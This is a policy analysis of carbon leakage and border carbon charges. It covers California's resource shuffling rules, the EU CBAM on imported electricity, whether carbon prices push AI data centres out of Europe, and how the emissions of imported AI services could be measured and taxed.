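California banned resource shuffling from the start. The rules define it as a scheme to get credit for emission reductions that have not occurred. Regulators at first wanted executives to swear under penalty of perjury that their companies had not taken part. Power traders said they could not tell which ordinary deals would count, and a federal energy commissioner warned that the rule could discourage sales to California and threaten its power supply. The state suspended the sworn statements in 2012 and later dropped them. It also published a list of permitted transactions, called safe harbours, including some short-term trades and some sales of coal plants.

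Southern California Edison's exit from the Four Corners coal plant in New Mexico shows why shuffling is hard to distinguish from a real cut in emissions. At the end of 2013 the utility sold its share of two units to an Arizona utility, which kept them running. The sale lowered Edison's reported emissions. But another California law already barred utilities from making new long-term investments in coal, and the buyer closed three older units at the site when it took over the share. To decide how much of this was shuffling, a regulator would have to know what both companies would have done without a carbon price.

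A second problem appeared in 2014, when California's grid operator opened its real-time power market to other western states. The market's software assigned outside plants to supply California, and it favoured clean ones because they needed few or no allowances. Coal and gas plants then supplied the customers those clean plants would otherwise have served. In 2018 the grid operator stopped plants from assigning power to California if they had already scheduled it for other customers. The state's air regulator also estimates the uncounted emissions and has retired allowances to cover them. This is sensible because it protects the cap without requiring proof of a trader's intentions, but it depends on an accurate estimate.

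### The EU's charge on imported electricity

The EU went to the opposite extreme with the CBAM, which has charged for electricity from neighbours such as Ukraine, Serbia and Morocco since January 2026. The trader who books space on the cross-border power line is normally liable. Importers normally use the default value, which is the average emissions rate of the exporting country's fossil-fuelled plants over five years. A supplier then gains nothing by shuffling or by building a dam, because importers pay the same for a megawatt-hour from a dam as for one from a coal plant.

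*The case for delaying the application of the EU’s carbon border levy* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel shortly before the charge began, argues that the EU should exempt electricity altogether or wait until 2028. It estimates the charge at 70 to 80 euros per MWh for power from Ukraine and the Western Balkans, while power in the EU typically sells for 50 to 100 euros. At a carbon price of 80 euros a tonne, that implies a default emissions rate of roughly 0.9 to 1 tonne per MWh, about the rate of an old coal plant. Yet countries tend to export power when they have a surplus, which is increasingly when it is sunny or windy. Britain closed its last coal plant in 2024, but a five-year average of its emissions still includes coal.

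Bruegel cites two modelling studies on the effects of charging for imported power. In one, charging for British power cut clean exports to the EU and raised combined emissions by 1.5 to 2.5 million tonnes a year. In the other, emissions fell by about 9 million tonnes in Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkans and rose by about 7 million in the EU, a net cut of 2 million tonnes, or 0.4%. Ukraine's power exports to the EU fell from 6 TWh to 2.5 TWh. At the EU prices Bruegel quotes, that would cost Ukraine, which is at war, 175 to 350 million euros a year in sales.

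The net cut may be larger than it looks. Power stations in the EU need allowances for their extra 7 million tonnes, which leaves fewer for other emitters under the fixed cap, whereas the neighbours' reduction of 9 million tonnes is not under such a cap. Bruegel's claim that electricity faces no obvious risk of carbon leakage is weaker than the rest of its case. Bruegel notes that EU generators lost their free allowances in 2013, but generators can recover carbon costs through the power price whether or not imports are a threat.

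Bruegel's objection to the default, which assumes that all the power came from fossil fuels, is much harder to answer. Bruegel would instead use the average emissions of the exporting country's grid, calculated every hour or every 15 minutes. This would reward clean power, but it could also undercount emissions. If a country exports an extra megawatt-hour of hydropower and burns more coal at home to replace it, the grid average barely changes. An hourly average is still a better guess than the default.

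The law does let neighbours win an exemption if they join their power markets to the EU's and commit to a carbon price that matches the EU's by 2030. Bruegel thought it unlikely that any of them could join their markets before 2028, so they would probably pay for at least two years even if they tried to qualify. The EU still went ahead with the charge. The deal of 1 December 2026 would change how importers count emissions, which addresses Bruegel's main complaint, but it keeps electricity in the CBAM.

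### When a government can collect

A government can collect a carbon charge on a foreign supply if a company in the supply chain needs something the government controls. Governments have used access to airports, ports and power lines in this way. The company must be easy to identify, be able to pass the cost on, and have more to lose by refusing than by paying, but it doesn't have to be the emitter.

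The event that triggers the charge also has to be hard to fake or move. An airline can't easily disguise a landing in Frankfurt, but a shipping company can easily change where a voyage starts unless the rules define which stops count.

Officials need records that somebody already keeps for another reason, such as fuel purchase records or power schedules. Where officials cannot tell from those records which plant served which customer, the government has to choose a default emissions rate. A low default undercharges dirty suppliers, and a high one overcharges clean suppliers unless they have a practical way to prove their emissions are lower. If suppliers can choose which plant to name as the source, the government may collect every allowance it is owed without any fall in emissions.

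Finally, powerful governments have to tolerate the charge. They are more likely to do so if it leaves them room to price the same emissions themselves, as the EU did with half of each voyage's emissions. The airline charge met every practical condition and a court upheld it, but it collapsed because China and the United States would not accept it.

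## Whether carbon prices drive computing abroad

Computing that moves abroad counts as carbon leakage only if carbon prices caused the move. If a company builds a data centre in Texas because it can get a grid connection sooner there, rather than to avoid Europe's carbon price, that is not leakage, even if the emissions are the same. The EU justifies free allocation and the CBAM as protection against leakage, so anyone who wants similar protection for computing has to show that carbon prices are driving it abroad.

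When Schmid and colleagues finished their study in December 2024, they knew of no earlier one on the question. They judged that leakage from AI data centres was probably limited. What companies have built since mostly supports that judgement, though some of the assumptions behind it no longer look sound.

### Moving a job or moving a building

Computing can leave a country in two ways. A company with servers in both Frankfurt and Virginia can send a job to Virginia because power is cheaper there, which is operational leakage in the study's terms. Or it can build its next data centre in Virginia because it expects European carbon prices to stay high, which is investment leakage. Investment leakage lasts as long as the building, whereas a company can move a job back within hours.

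Suppose a training run draws 100 MW for three months and so uses 219,000 MWh. At the earlier figure of 32 euros per MWh, the carbon price adds about 7 million euros. A company with idle chips in both places saves that money by choosing Virginia. If its American chips are busy, it has to pay for others, which costs far more than it saves. Three months' use of a data centre that costs 4 to 5 billion dollars and lasts five years comes to 200 to 250 million dollars. Operational leakage therefore depends on companies having spare chips where power is cheaper.

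### Which AI tasks can move

Training a model is easier to move than running it for users, because no user is waiting for an answer. Engineers can also split a training run between sites, for example by training a copy of the model at each site on part of the data and combining the results at intervals. But large datasets are slow and expensive to send, and the law may require medical records to stay where they are. Some developers train models on users' phones or other devices so that personal data never leaves the device, and that work cannot move.

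Inference usually has to be fast, but distance rarely makes it too slow. People can converse naturally over the internet with round-trip delays of up to 300 milliseconds, and Schmid and colleagues cite a videoconference that stayed within this limit over a 27,000-kilometre connection. Companies keep copies of their models near users mainly to avoid congested networks. Self-driving cars and some patient monitoring need faster or more reliable responses.

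In Chen and Zong's simulation of a day with 600,000 inference tasks, sending tasks to cleaner grids cut emissions by 38% compared with always choosing the fastest option. An operator could use similar software to look for cheap power instead. But the simulated data centres were only 37% busy, which left far more room to move work than most AI companies have.

Data rules keep some computing from moving abroad. By early 2023, 40 countries had adopted nearly 100 measures on where companies must keep data, and more than two-thirds of these both required storage at home and restricted transfers abroad. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, limits transfers of personal data, but it allows them to countries with comparable protection and does not apply to training data that contains nothing personal.

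### How much could leave

No country publishes figures for AI's electricity use, so Schmid and colleagues estimated them. They took the median of several industry forecasts, which gave 43 TWh worldwide in 2024 and 304 TWh in 2028. They divided these totals among countries according to where 22 large operators have their data centres, then multiplied each country's share by the average carbon intensity of its grid in 2024 to estimate emissions.

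The last two columns of the table show the emissions from AI work that could technically move elsewhere in 2028.

| Country | AI electricity, 2024 (TWh) | AI electricity, 2028 (TWh) | AI emissions, 2028 (million tonnes) | Movable, as published | Movable, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.1 | 127.8 | 47.2 | 21.5 | 18.6 |
| China | 8.5 | 60.4 | 35.2 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| Germany | 1.8 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
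| Ireland | 1.4 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Japan | 0.9 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| India | 0.8 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Netherlands | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The study assumes that in 2028 training will use 30% of AI's electricity and inference 70%, and that half of training and 35% of inference could move. That makes 39.5% of the electricity movable. The published results use 45.5%, which is the result of swapping the training and inference shares. This looks like a mistake, and the recalculation corrects it. With either figure, Germany's movable emissions are about 0.3% of the country's projected total.

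These figures are upper bounds on how much computing could move abroad, and they don't measure the effect on the climate. Germany's movable computing would use about 4.9 TWh in 2028, which on average American power would cause 1.8 million tonnes of emissions, close to what it would cause in Germany. But unless the EU cancelled the allowances Germany no longer needed, other emitters could use them, and nearly all of the 1.8 million tonnes would add to global emissions.

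The study sets a second limit by assuming that AI chips are 80% busy, which leaves room for 61 TWh of extra work worldwide in 2028. This would be the bottleneck, as the study describes it, if every country tried to move its work at once, but not if only Europe did. The EU has about 16% of the capacity, so its movable work would use about 19 TWh, while idle chips elsewhere could handle 51 TWh. Operators need some of those chips for busy hours and breakdowns, but the study's figures still leave enough room abroad for Europe's movable work.

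### Why the study expected little leakage

Schmid and colleagues estimate that German data centres paid about 2 billion euros for electricity in 2022 and would have paid about 0.75 billion for the same electricity in the United States. Rising allowance prices accounted for 220 million euros, or 11%, of the German bill. Without that increase, German operators would still have paid more than twice the American price, so an operator that cared mainly about cheap power had good reason to leave anyway.

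Equipment also costs more than electricity. Experts interviewed for the study put electricity at no more than a third of the total cost of owning a data centre, so an 11% rise in the power bill adds less than 4% to the total. Energy is an even smaller share of the cost of developing a model. The study cites estimates of 6% for GPT-4 and 4% for Google's Gemini Ultra, at American power prices.

The paper also predicted that data centres would pass higher costs on to customers, because there are few large operators and switching between them is difficult. This argument is incomplete, since a customer who faces a higher price in Frankfurt can still choose Virginia for the next project. Better evidence comes from the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, when European power prices rose steeply. One interviewee reported that customers who rent space in shared data centres did not move out of Europe on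 any large scale. This is a single account, but the rise in power prices was a much bigger shock than the carbon price.

Finally, AI companies were competing for customers and could not get enough chips, so they cared more about having capacity than about running it cheaply. According to the paper, this could change if the industry built too many data centres, because companies could then choose among idle ones by running cost.

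### What companies have built since

Cloud companies have kept building in places where power stations pay for carbon. In Chen and Zong's 2025 data, 17 of the 54 European cloud sites were new since 2022, counting planned ones. Fourteen of the new sites are in EU countries, including four in Spain and three in France. Two are in the United Kingdom, which has its own emissions trading scheme, and one is in Serbia. The United States has seven new sites in the same data. Site counts don't measure size, and the United States is far ahead in planned capacity, but this pattern would be unlikely if carbon prices were driving the industry out of Europe.

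Europe's data-centre market is still growing more slowly than its competitors'. The German government's data-centre strategy, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), puts recent market growth at 24.4% in the United States, 22% in Asia and the Pacific and 20% in Europe. It reports that new capacity is going to places with cheap energy, plenty of renewable power and quick permits, such as Scandinavia, the United Arab Emirates and parts of the United States.

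Scandinavia's presence on that list doesn't fit the leakage argument well, because its power stations are in the EU ETS. A data centre that goes to Sweden instead of Frankfurt stays under the same emissions cap. *From Gridlock to Grid Asset* (Le Goff, Inderwildi and colleagues, 2025), a report for the think tank CERRE, also describes projects shifting towards the Nordic countries because of differences in power prices, grid capacity and planning rules.

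Access to the grid has become the main constraint on building data centres. In Germany, they compete for connections with battery projects that have requested more than 100 gigawatts on the transmission network alone. Le Goff and colleagues found that data centres worsen the shortage by routinely reserving 30% to 40% more capacity than they use. Several governments, including those of Ireland and the Netherlands, have also restricted new data centres at times. A developer that builds in Ohio because it was turned away in Amsterdam has not moved because of the carbon price.

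Delays in opening a data centre cost far more than carbon pricing. Leaving a finished 100 MW AI data centre idle for a month costs its owner about 67 to 83 million dollars in lost use of equipment and buildings. That is roughly equal to one or two years of European carbon costs, calculated earlier at 35 to 70 million euros a year.

The rush to build gas plants beside American data centres fits this explanation. The IEA puts the planned on-site gas capacity for data centres in the United States at 47 gigawatts. Satellite images show that developers have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects, which would be around 9 gigawatts if the same share holds for capacity. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

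Generating power from gas on site is expensive. The IEA calculates that developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre draws, because AI computing causes large, sudden swings in demand. Developers accept the extra expense because grid connections are slow. The lack of a carbon price makes on-site gas cheaper, but most of these developers were choosing between American sites, and avoiding the EU's carbon price was not one of their reasons.

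The study's assumption of scarce capacity has held, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. The forecast of 304 TWh for 2028 also looks reasonable, because the IEA's growth rates imply about 290 to 330 TWh for AI-focused data centres that year. But the 2024 figure of 43 TWh was probably less than half the true amount.

The assumption that AI is spread around the world in the same way as other computing looks weaker. According to the German government, AI and scientific supercomputing use about 15% of the country's data-centre capacity, and Germany has no large commercial data centre devoted to AI. If they use the same share of data-centre electricity, they consume about 3 TWh. That is 2% of the electricity AI used worldwide in 2025, half the share that the study gave Germany. Germany therefore has less AI computing to lose than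 the table suggests.

The study also assumed that technology companies' climate pledges would limit leakage. These companies still signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. But a company that builds its own gas plant to open sooner is unlikely to turn down a cheaper site because of the site's emissions. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* reports that the IEA expects American investment in fossil-fuelled power stations to overtake China's in 2026, partly because of AI.

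The price comparison has changed most. The 11% figure was based only on the rise in allowance prices up to 2021, measured against power bills from a crisis year. Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) quotes the IEA's finding that energy-intensive industries in the EU paid more than twice the American power price in 2025, and nearly 50% more than the Chinese price. If an American data centre pays 75 euros per MWh and a German one pays 150, the 40 to 80 euros per MWh that carbon adds in Europe at today's allowance prices would explain between half and all of the gap. In 2022, carbon explained less than a fifth of the gap.

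This makes investment leakage more plausible than the study suggested. Carbon costs of 35 to 70 million euros a year equal about 4% to 10% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre's equipment and buildings. Companies accept a difference of that size while chips and grid connections are scarce, but in a glut it could determine where they build.

### What happened in heavy industry

Researchers have studied leakage in heavy industry for much longer than in computing. Schmid and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD analysis suggesting that leakage through trade offsets around 13% of a country's emissions cuts. On that estimate, if a carbon price cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes, emissions abroad rise by about 13 tonnes, so most of the benefit remains.

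Other studies also find modest effects. Verde's 2020 review found no clear evidence of leakage in the early years of the EU ETS. Wang and Kuusi found that the system moderately raised the carbon content of EU imports. Saussay and Sato found that in most cases energy prices did not affect where companies invested, especially between rich countries, but that they had a stronger effect in energy-intensive industries.

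These results do not apply directly to computing. Most of the data come from years when allowances were cheap, and factories received many of theirs free. Data centres get neither free allowances for the power they buy nor compensation for its carbon cost. Energy also makes up a larger share of their costs than it does for cement or steel, according to the study. But steelmakers sell a standard product on thin margins and cannot easily raise prices, while AI companies have had more demand than they could meet. The 13% figure illustrates that leakage rarely cancels a climate policy, but it is not a valid estimate for data centres.

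### Compensation for carbon costs in power bills

EU governments may refund part of the carbon cost that some industries pay through their electricity bills. The refunds are meant to prevent carbon leakage in industries such as aluminium, which use a lot of power and compete with producers abroad. In December 2025 the European Commission made more industries eligible, citing the sustained rise in Emissions Trading System (ETS) costs (*Commission amends ETS State aid Guidelines to tackle carbon leakage*, 2025).

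Data centres are not on the list. The new rules, in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission amending the Guidelines on certain State aid measures* (2026), allow refunds of up to 80% for industries already covered and 75% for those added. The additions include batteries, glass, plastics and malt. A government can ask the Commission to approve another industry if it has at least three years of EU-wide data, checked by an independent expert, showing that the industry passes two tests:

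- Imports and exports must together exceed 20% of the EU market.
- The industry's electricity must cause more than 0.32 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro of value added.

The German government is pressing the European Commission to include data centres. It argues that companies build data centres for training and running AI where electricity is cheap and reliable. Germany has an interest in the outcome because it wants to at least double its data-centre capacity by 2030.

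To pass the emissions test, the 100 MW data centre in the earlier example, whose electricity causes 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year, would need value added below 1.1 billion euros. A company that rents out space and power to customers with their own servers would probably be well under that limit. A company that owns the AI chips might not be, because its value added has to cover equipment and building costs of 800 million to 1 billion dollars a year, plus wages and profit. The Commission would judge the industry as a whole but, oddly, the more AI the industry contained, the harder it would be for it to qualify.

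The trade test may be harder to meet. No official statistics track data flows across borders, so a government would struggle to prove how much computing the EU imports.

Compensating data centres for the carbon costs in their electricity prices would be expensive. The Commission assumes that German electricity prices include the cost of 0.73 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. At 80 euros a tonne and a 75% refund, a 100 MW data centre could receive up to 38 million euros a year. If every data centre in Germany qualified, refunds on their 21 TWh would total about 920 million euros. Efficiency benchmarks would reduce both figures. There is little evidence that carbon prices are driving data centres away, so most of this money would go to companies that were staying anyway.

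The campaign group Carbon Market Watch opposes any widening of the scheme in its response to the Commission, *Technical updates of the Emissions Trading System (ETS) State aid guidelines* (2025). It notes that EU law treats protection against leakage as temporary, and it wants an end date for compensation. The Commission instead plans to work on support for the years after 2030.

Germany also has an option for temporary relief on electricity prices under a different set of EU rules. A legal opinion for the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) notes that data centres are not explicitly named on that list either.

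### Computing that was never in Europe

Most of the computing that Europeans buy from abroad did not move there from Europe. When someone in Lyon uses a chatbot that runs in Virginia, the emissions occur in the United States. They count as leakage only if, without the carbon price, the work would have been done in Europe. Otherwise they are imported emissions, like those from making a phone in China that was never made in Europe.

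The scale of these imports is uncertain. Schmid and colleagues used trade in computer services as a rough guide and found that most European countries import more than they export, while the United States, China and India export more than they import. The guide is rough because computer services include programming and consulting as well as data centres, and a dollar of consulting uses far less electricity than a dollar of AI computing. World trade in services delivered over the internet roughly quadrupled in value between 2005 and 2023.

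Leakage can be much smaller than total imported emissions. Suppose Europeans use AI services that consume 10 TWh a year in American data centres. At the average American carbon intensity, that causes 3.7 million tonnes of emissions. If 5% of the work would have been done in Europe without a carbon price, leakage is about 0.2 million tonnes, and the other 3.5 million are imported for other reasons. A European company that starts using more of these services increases imported emissions without adding to leakage.

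The headline of Clean Energy Wire's news report on the German study, *AI growth in EU could lead to higher emissions abroad*, would be true even if carbon prices caused no leakage. Refunding carbon costs to European data centres would not reduce imported emissions that have other causes. Schmid and colleagues suggest extending the CBAM to AI services, which would in principle cover imported emissions from leakage and from other causes, since a border charge applies to an import regardless of why the supplier chose its location.

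## Measuring the emissions of an imported AI service

When the EU charges for the emissions from making imported steel, a verifier can visit the mill and compare its fuel use with the amount of steel it ships. But the chips that run an AI service may serve customers in dozens of countries at once. A tax authority would have to know how much electricity the chips used for European customers, which power stations supplied it, and how much to add for training the model and making the chips.

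The basic formula is simple:

**Emissions = inference electricity × carbon intensity + share of training emissions + share of hardware emissions**

Inference uses electricity for the AI chips, the rest of the server, machines kept idle for busy periods, and the building's cooling and power supply. Engineers usually account for the building with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use. A PUE of 1.1 means cooling and other overheads add 10% to the electricity the computing equipment uses.

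### The carbon cost of a query

If a query uses 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) and the power stations supplying it emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the query causes 0.12 grams of emissions. At a carbon price of 80 euros a tonne, the carbon cost of a thousand queries is about one cent.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of AI's electricity use and adjusts them to cover the same equipment. The table applies the same carbon intensity and price to its values.

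| Task | Electricity (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Emissions (grams) | Carbon cost per 1,000 (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 50 | 4.00 |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 60 | 4.80 |
| Developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 860 | 69 |

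The chat figure is fairly reliable. Five estimates for ordinary chat services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. They include Google's measurement of 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini app and the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive gave for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining what it included. Google's figure drops to 0.10 Wh if only the active AI chips are counted. Bahi's values leave out training, hardware and idle machines, and idle machines make up 10% of Google's 0.24 Wh.

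Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, which takes about 14 times as much electricity as a short chat answer. That estimate is weaker because nine of the ten values behind it come from a single modelling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on cutting agents' emissions, starts from an estimate of 33.8 Wh for one long prompt to GPT-5, while general-purpose factors based on Google's measurement give about 5 Wh for a prompt of the same length. GPT-5 with heavy reasoning probably uses more than Google's typical model, but a tax bill shouldn't depend on which estimate an official happens to use.

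The emissions of AI agents are even harder to measure. One instruction can set off fifty or more calls to the model, and each call may include everything the agent has read and written so far. Providers cache, or save, some of the earlier processing, so rereading old text takes less energy than reading new text, but no provider discloses how much less. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) examined ten weeks of real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and counted 0.99 billion tokens over 752 tasks, or about 1.3 million per task. Using one analyst's energy factors, which Bahi reproduces, 1.3 million input tokens take about 50 Wh if all are cached and about 510 Wh if all are new. Bahi calls his own agent figures the least certain in the database because they rest on the logs of two people.

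A developer who used coding agents at Bahi's rate for 220 days a year would add only 15 euros a year in carbon costs. But agents can greatly increase a service's total electricity use. If 99 people each send a 0.24 Wh prompt and one person gives an agent a 150 Wh task, the median is still 0.24 Wh, while the average is 1.74 Wh. An authority that multiplied Google's median by the number of requests would in this case miss 86% of the electricity.

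### A year's contract

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a hypothetical finance company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model run in the eastern United States. The company sends the model 13.2 billion tokens a year and gets 4.4 billion back. Output takes about three times as much energy per token as input, because the model can process many input tokens at once but generates output tokens one at a time. Several of the paper's contributors work for Watershed, which sells carbon-accounting software.

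| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, reading input | 13,200 million tokens × 0.32 kWh per million | 4,224 kWh |
| Servers, writing output | 4,400 million tokens × 0.96 kWh per million | 4,224 kWh |
| Whole site | 8,448 kWh × PUE of 1.45 | 12,250 kWh |
| Emissions from electricity | 12,250 kWh × 282 grams | 3.45 tonnes |
| Hardware | 17,600 million tokens × 0.017 kg per million | 0.30 tonnes |
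| Training | 17,600 million tokens × 0.1 kg per million | 1.76 tonnes |
| **Total** | | **5.51 tonnes** |

The paper's own total is slightly lower, at 5.4 tonnes. At 80 euros a tonne, the carbon cost is about 440 euros, or roughly half a percent of the contract.

The calculation seems to count cooling twice. The two electricity factors come from Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, which already includes cooling, and the PUE then adds it again. Counting cooling only once gives a total of 4.4 tonnes, close to the 4.5 tonnes that Bistline and colleagues get when they apply Google's figure directly.

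The crudest method multiplies spending by the data-processing industry's average emissions, 0.134 kilograms per dollar, and gives 13.4 tonnes. This estimate is too high here because leading AI models are expensive relative to the electricity they use. A charge based on spending would also halve if the provider halved its prices, even though the power stations emitted the same amount.

It would make more sense to base a tax on metered electricity. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MW all year, or 876,000 MWh, on a grid that emits 282 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity use then causes 247,000 tonnes of emissions. If work for European customers took up 15% of the hours its AI chips were running, the European share is 37,000 tonnes, and the tax at 80 euros a tonne is 3 million euros. The meter reading already includes cooling and idle machines, so nobody has to estimate them. Dividing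 up the total by chip-hours, weighted by how much power each kind of chip draws, is also more accurate than dividing it up by tokens.

If the data centre burns gas on site, the authority should use its fuel records for that part of the supply, because a grid average leaves out on-site emissions. Bistline and colleagues report that about 30% of planned American data-centre capacity would come with its own generation, nearly three-quarters of it powered by gas.

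Hardware matters least, accounting for 4% to 11% of emissions in the contract example, depending on the method. The CBAM does not charge for chips that go into European data centres, so charging for those in foreign ones would put imported computing at a disadvantage for very little gain in accuracy.

### Which power stations count

The choice of carbon intensity affects the charge far more than any detail of the hardware. The GHG Protocol, whose standards most large companies use to report emissions, requires them to report two figures for emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based figure uses the average intensity of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the intensity of the power the company has contracted to buy, including renewable energy certificates.

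This example places the same 100 MW data centre in Virginia. Its owner buys enough solar certificates to match its electricity use over the year, but the solar farms cover only an illustrative 40% of that use when matched hour by hour. The marginal rate is Chen and Zong's estimate, given earlier.

| Method | Emissions (tonnes) | Charge at 80 euros (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based, grid average of 282 grams | 247,000 | 19.8 |
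| Market-based, matched over the year | 0 | 0 |
| Market-based, matched hourly, the rest at the grid average | 148,000 | 11.9 |
| Market-based, matched hourly, the rest at a gas plant's 400 grams | 210,000 | 16.8 |
| Marginal rate of 567 grams | 497,000 | 39.7 |

Meta reports that training its Llama 3.3 model emitted 11,390 tonnes under the location-based method and zero under the market-based method. At a carbon price of 80 euros a tonne, Meta would owe about 911,000 euros under the first method and nothing under the second.

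Annual matching is a poor basis for a tax because it lets companies make the claims on old plants and midday solar power that the Clean Cloud Act would rule out. Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) object in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy." They wanted cloud companies to show customers the marginal emissions rate at each place and time, so that engineers could see how much moving or delaying a job would change emissions.

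The marginal rate is less suitable for a tax bill. It comes from a model, so an auditor cannot check it against a meter. In Virginia it is also about twice the average, so charging every customer at that rate would bill them for about twice as much carbon as the power stations emit. A fair counterargument is that European data centres already pay for carbon roughly in this way, because the marginal plant sets the power price. A border charge based on averages would therefore cost a data centre on a clean foreign grid less than one in France pays for carbon through its power price. Still, averages are public and hard to manipulate, and an authority could add credits for new clean plants that generate in the same hour as the data centre uses the power.

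Bistline and colleagues mention another candidate, the long-run marginal rate, which accounts for the power stations built because demand keeps growing. In theory it fits a fast-growing industry better, but it requires a forecast of what utilities will build, and experts disagree about how to make that forecast.

### The unfinished revision of the electricity rules

The GHG Protocol has been revising these rules since 2022. Its main proposals would require large companies to match clean-power purchases to their electricity use hour by hour, and to count only plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. A company with no suitable regional figure for its unmatched electricity would have to assume it came from fossil fuels. Existing long-term contracts could stay under the old rules, and smaller companies could keep matching annually.

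The consultation ended in January 2026 after nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), hourly matching and the delivery rule had low support, especially among companies and industry groups. Many respondents said tighter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Others thought the proposals too weak because they would still allow claims on old plants. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, which probably helps explain the low support for the stricter rules. The fossil-fuel assumption had more support.

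In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several market-based methods instead of choosing one. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation was planned for later that year and the new standard for 2027. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation each hour.

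A government that wanted to tax imported computing could write its own rule without waiting, and would probably be wise to, because a voluntary standard, unlike a tax, needs the continued support of the companies that use it.

### Sharing out training emissions

Most of the emissions from training a model occur before it has any customers. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of the research, describes one way to allocate these emissions, dividing them by the number of requests the developer expects over the model's lifetime, but nobody knows the actual number until the developer retires the model.

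Bistline and colleagues assume 10,000 tonnes of training emissions spread over 100 trillion tokens of lifetime use, which gives the 0.1 kilograms per million tokens in the contract example. If the model processes only 10 trillion tokens, the contract's emissions rise from 5.5 to 21 tonnes, and training accounts for about 83% of the total. At 1,000 trillion tokens, the total falls to 3.9 tonnes and training's share to about 5%.

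Both assumptions look low for a leading model. The 10,000 tonnes comes from Llama 3.3, which is much smaller than the biggest models. A training run that draws 100 MW for three months, as in an earlier example, would emit about 81,000 tonnes on the average American grid. That excludes failed runs and experiments, and final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on computing for research and development, according to Epoch AI research cited by Bistline and colleagues. Song and colleagues report that ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year before. At 500 tokens per message, that traffic would pass 100 trillion tokens in 76 days, although it is split among several models. The two errors partly cancel out, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

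A tax authority could avoid forecasting by dividing each year's training emissions among customers in proportion to their use that year. If a developer emitted 80,000 tonnes from training in 2027 and European customers accounted for 20% of its inference, the European share would be 16,000 tonnes, and the charge would be about 1.3 million euros at 80 euros a tonne. The authority would need a special rule for new companies, which train their first model before they have any customers. It would also have to deduct any carbon price the developer had already paid on the electricity for training.

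Developers also use distillation, which means training small models on the answers of large ones. Bistline and colleagues would count the electricity that the large model used to produce those answers, but none of the emissions from training the large model. Manufacturers treat recycled aluminium the same way, counting the energy for remelting and leaving the original smelter's emissions with the first product. The rule avoids double counting and rewards developers for replacing large models with small ones.

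### When a model crosses the border

If a company trains a model in Texas and copies the model file to servers in Frankfurt, the data centre operator there already pays the EU carbon price through its power bill when the model answers European customers, but the emissions from training go uncharged. To charge for them, the authority would have to treat copying the file as an import, and the file might cross the border once and then serve millions of people.

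If a model is trained in Sweden but runs on servers in Virginia, the EU carbon price already covers the emissions from training, so the authority should charge companies that supply the service to European customers only for the emissions from inference. To do this, it would need a record of where each model was trained, and few developers publish that information.

Emissions are hardest to measure for openly released models. Anyone can download Llama 3.3 and run it privately, so Meta cannot count how often people use it, and there is no sale to attach a charge to. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) shows that researchers can estimate an open model's training emissions from the amount of computation used. The paper leaves open how to divide those emissions among the developer and everyone who later uses the model.

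The simplest solution is to charge only for inference at first, not training. A company could then avoid the charge by moving its inference to Europe, but the electricity would then fall under the EU's emissions cap. Bistline and colleagues suggest that developers report training separately, which would let an authority add it later without changing the rest of the calculation.

### Requests served from several countries

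AI companies send requests to different data centres depending on where the user is and which sites have spare capacity. An AI agent used in Lyon might call a model in Ireland, then one in Virginia, then a safety filter somewhere else. Customers who reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon can usually see which region served them, but people who use a chat app generally can't, so the authority would need the provider's routing logs.

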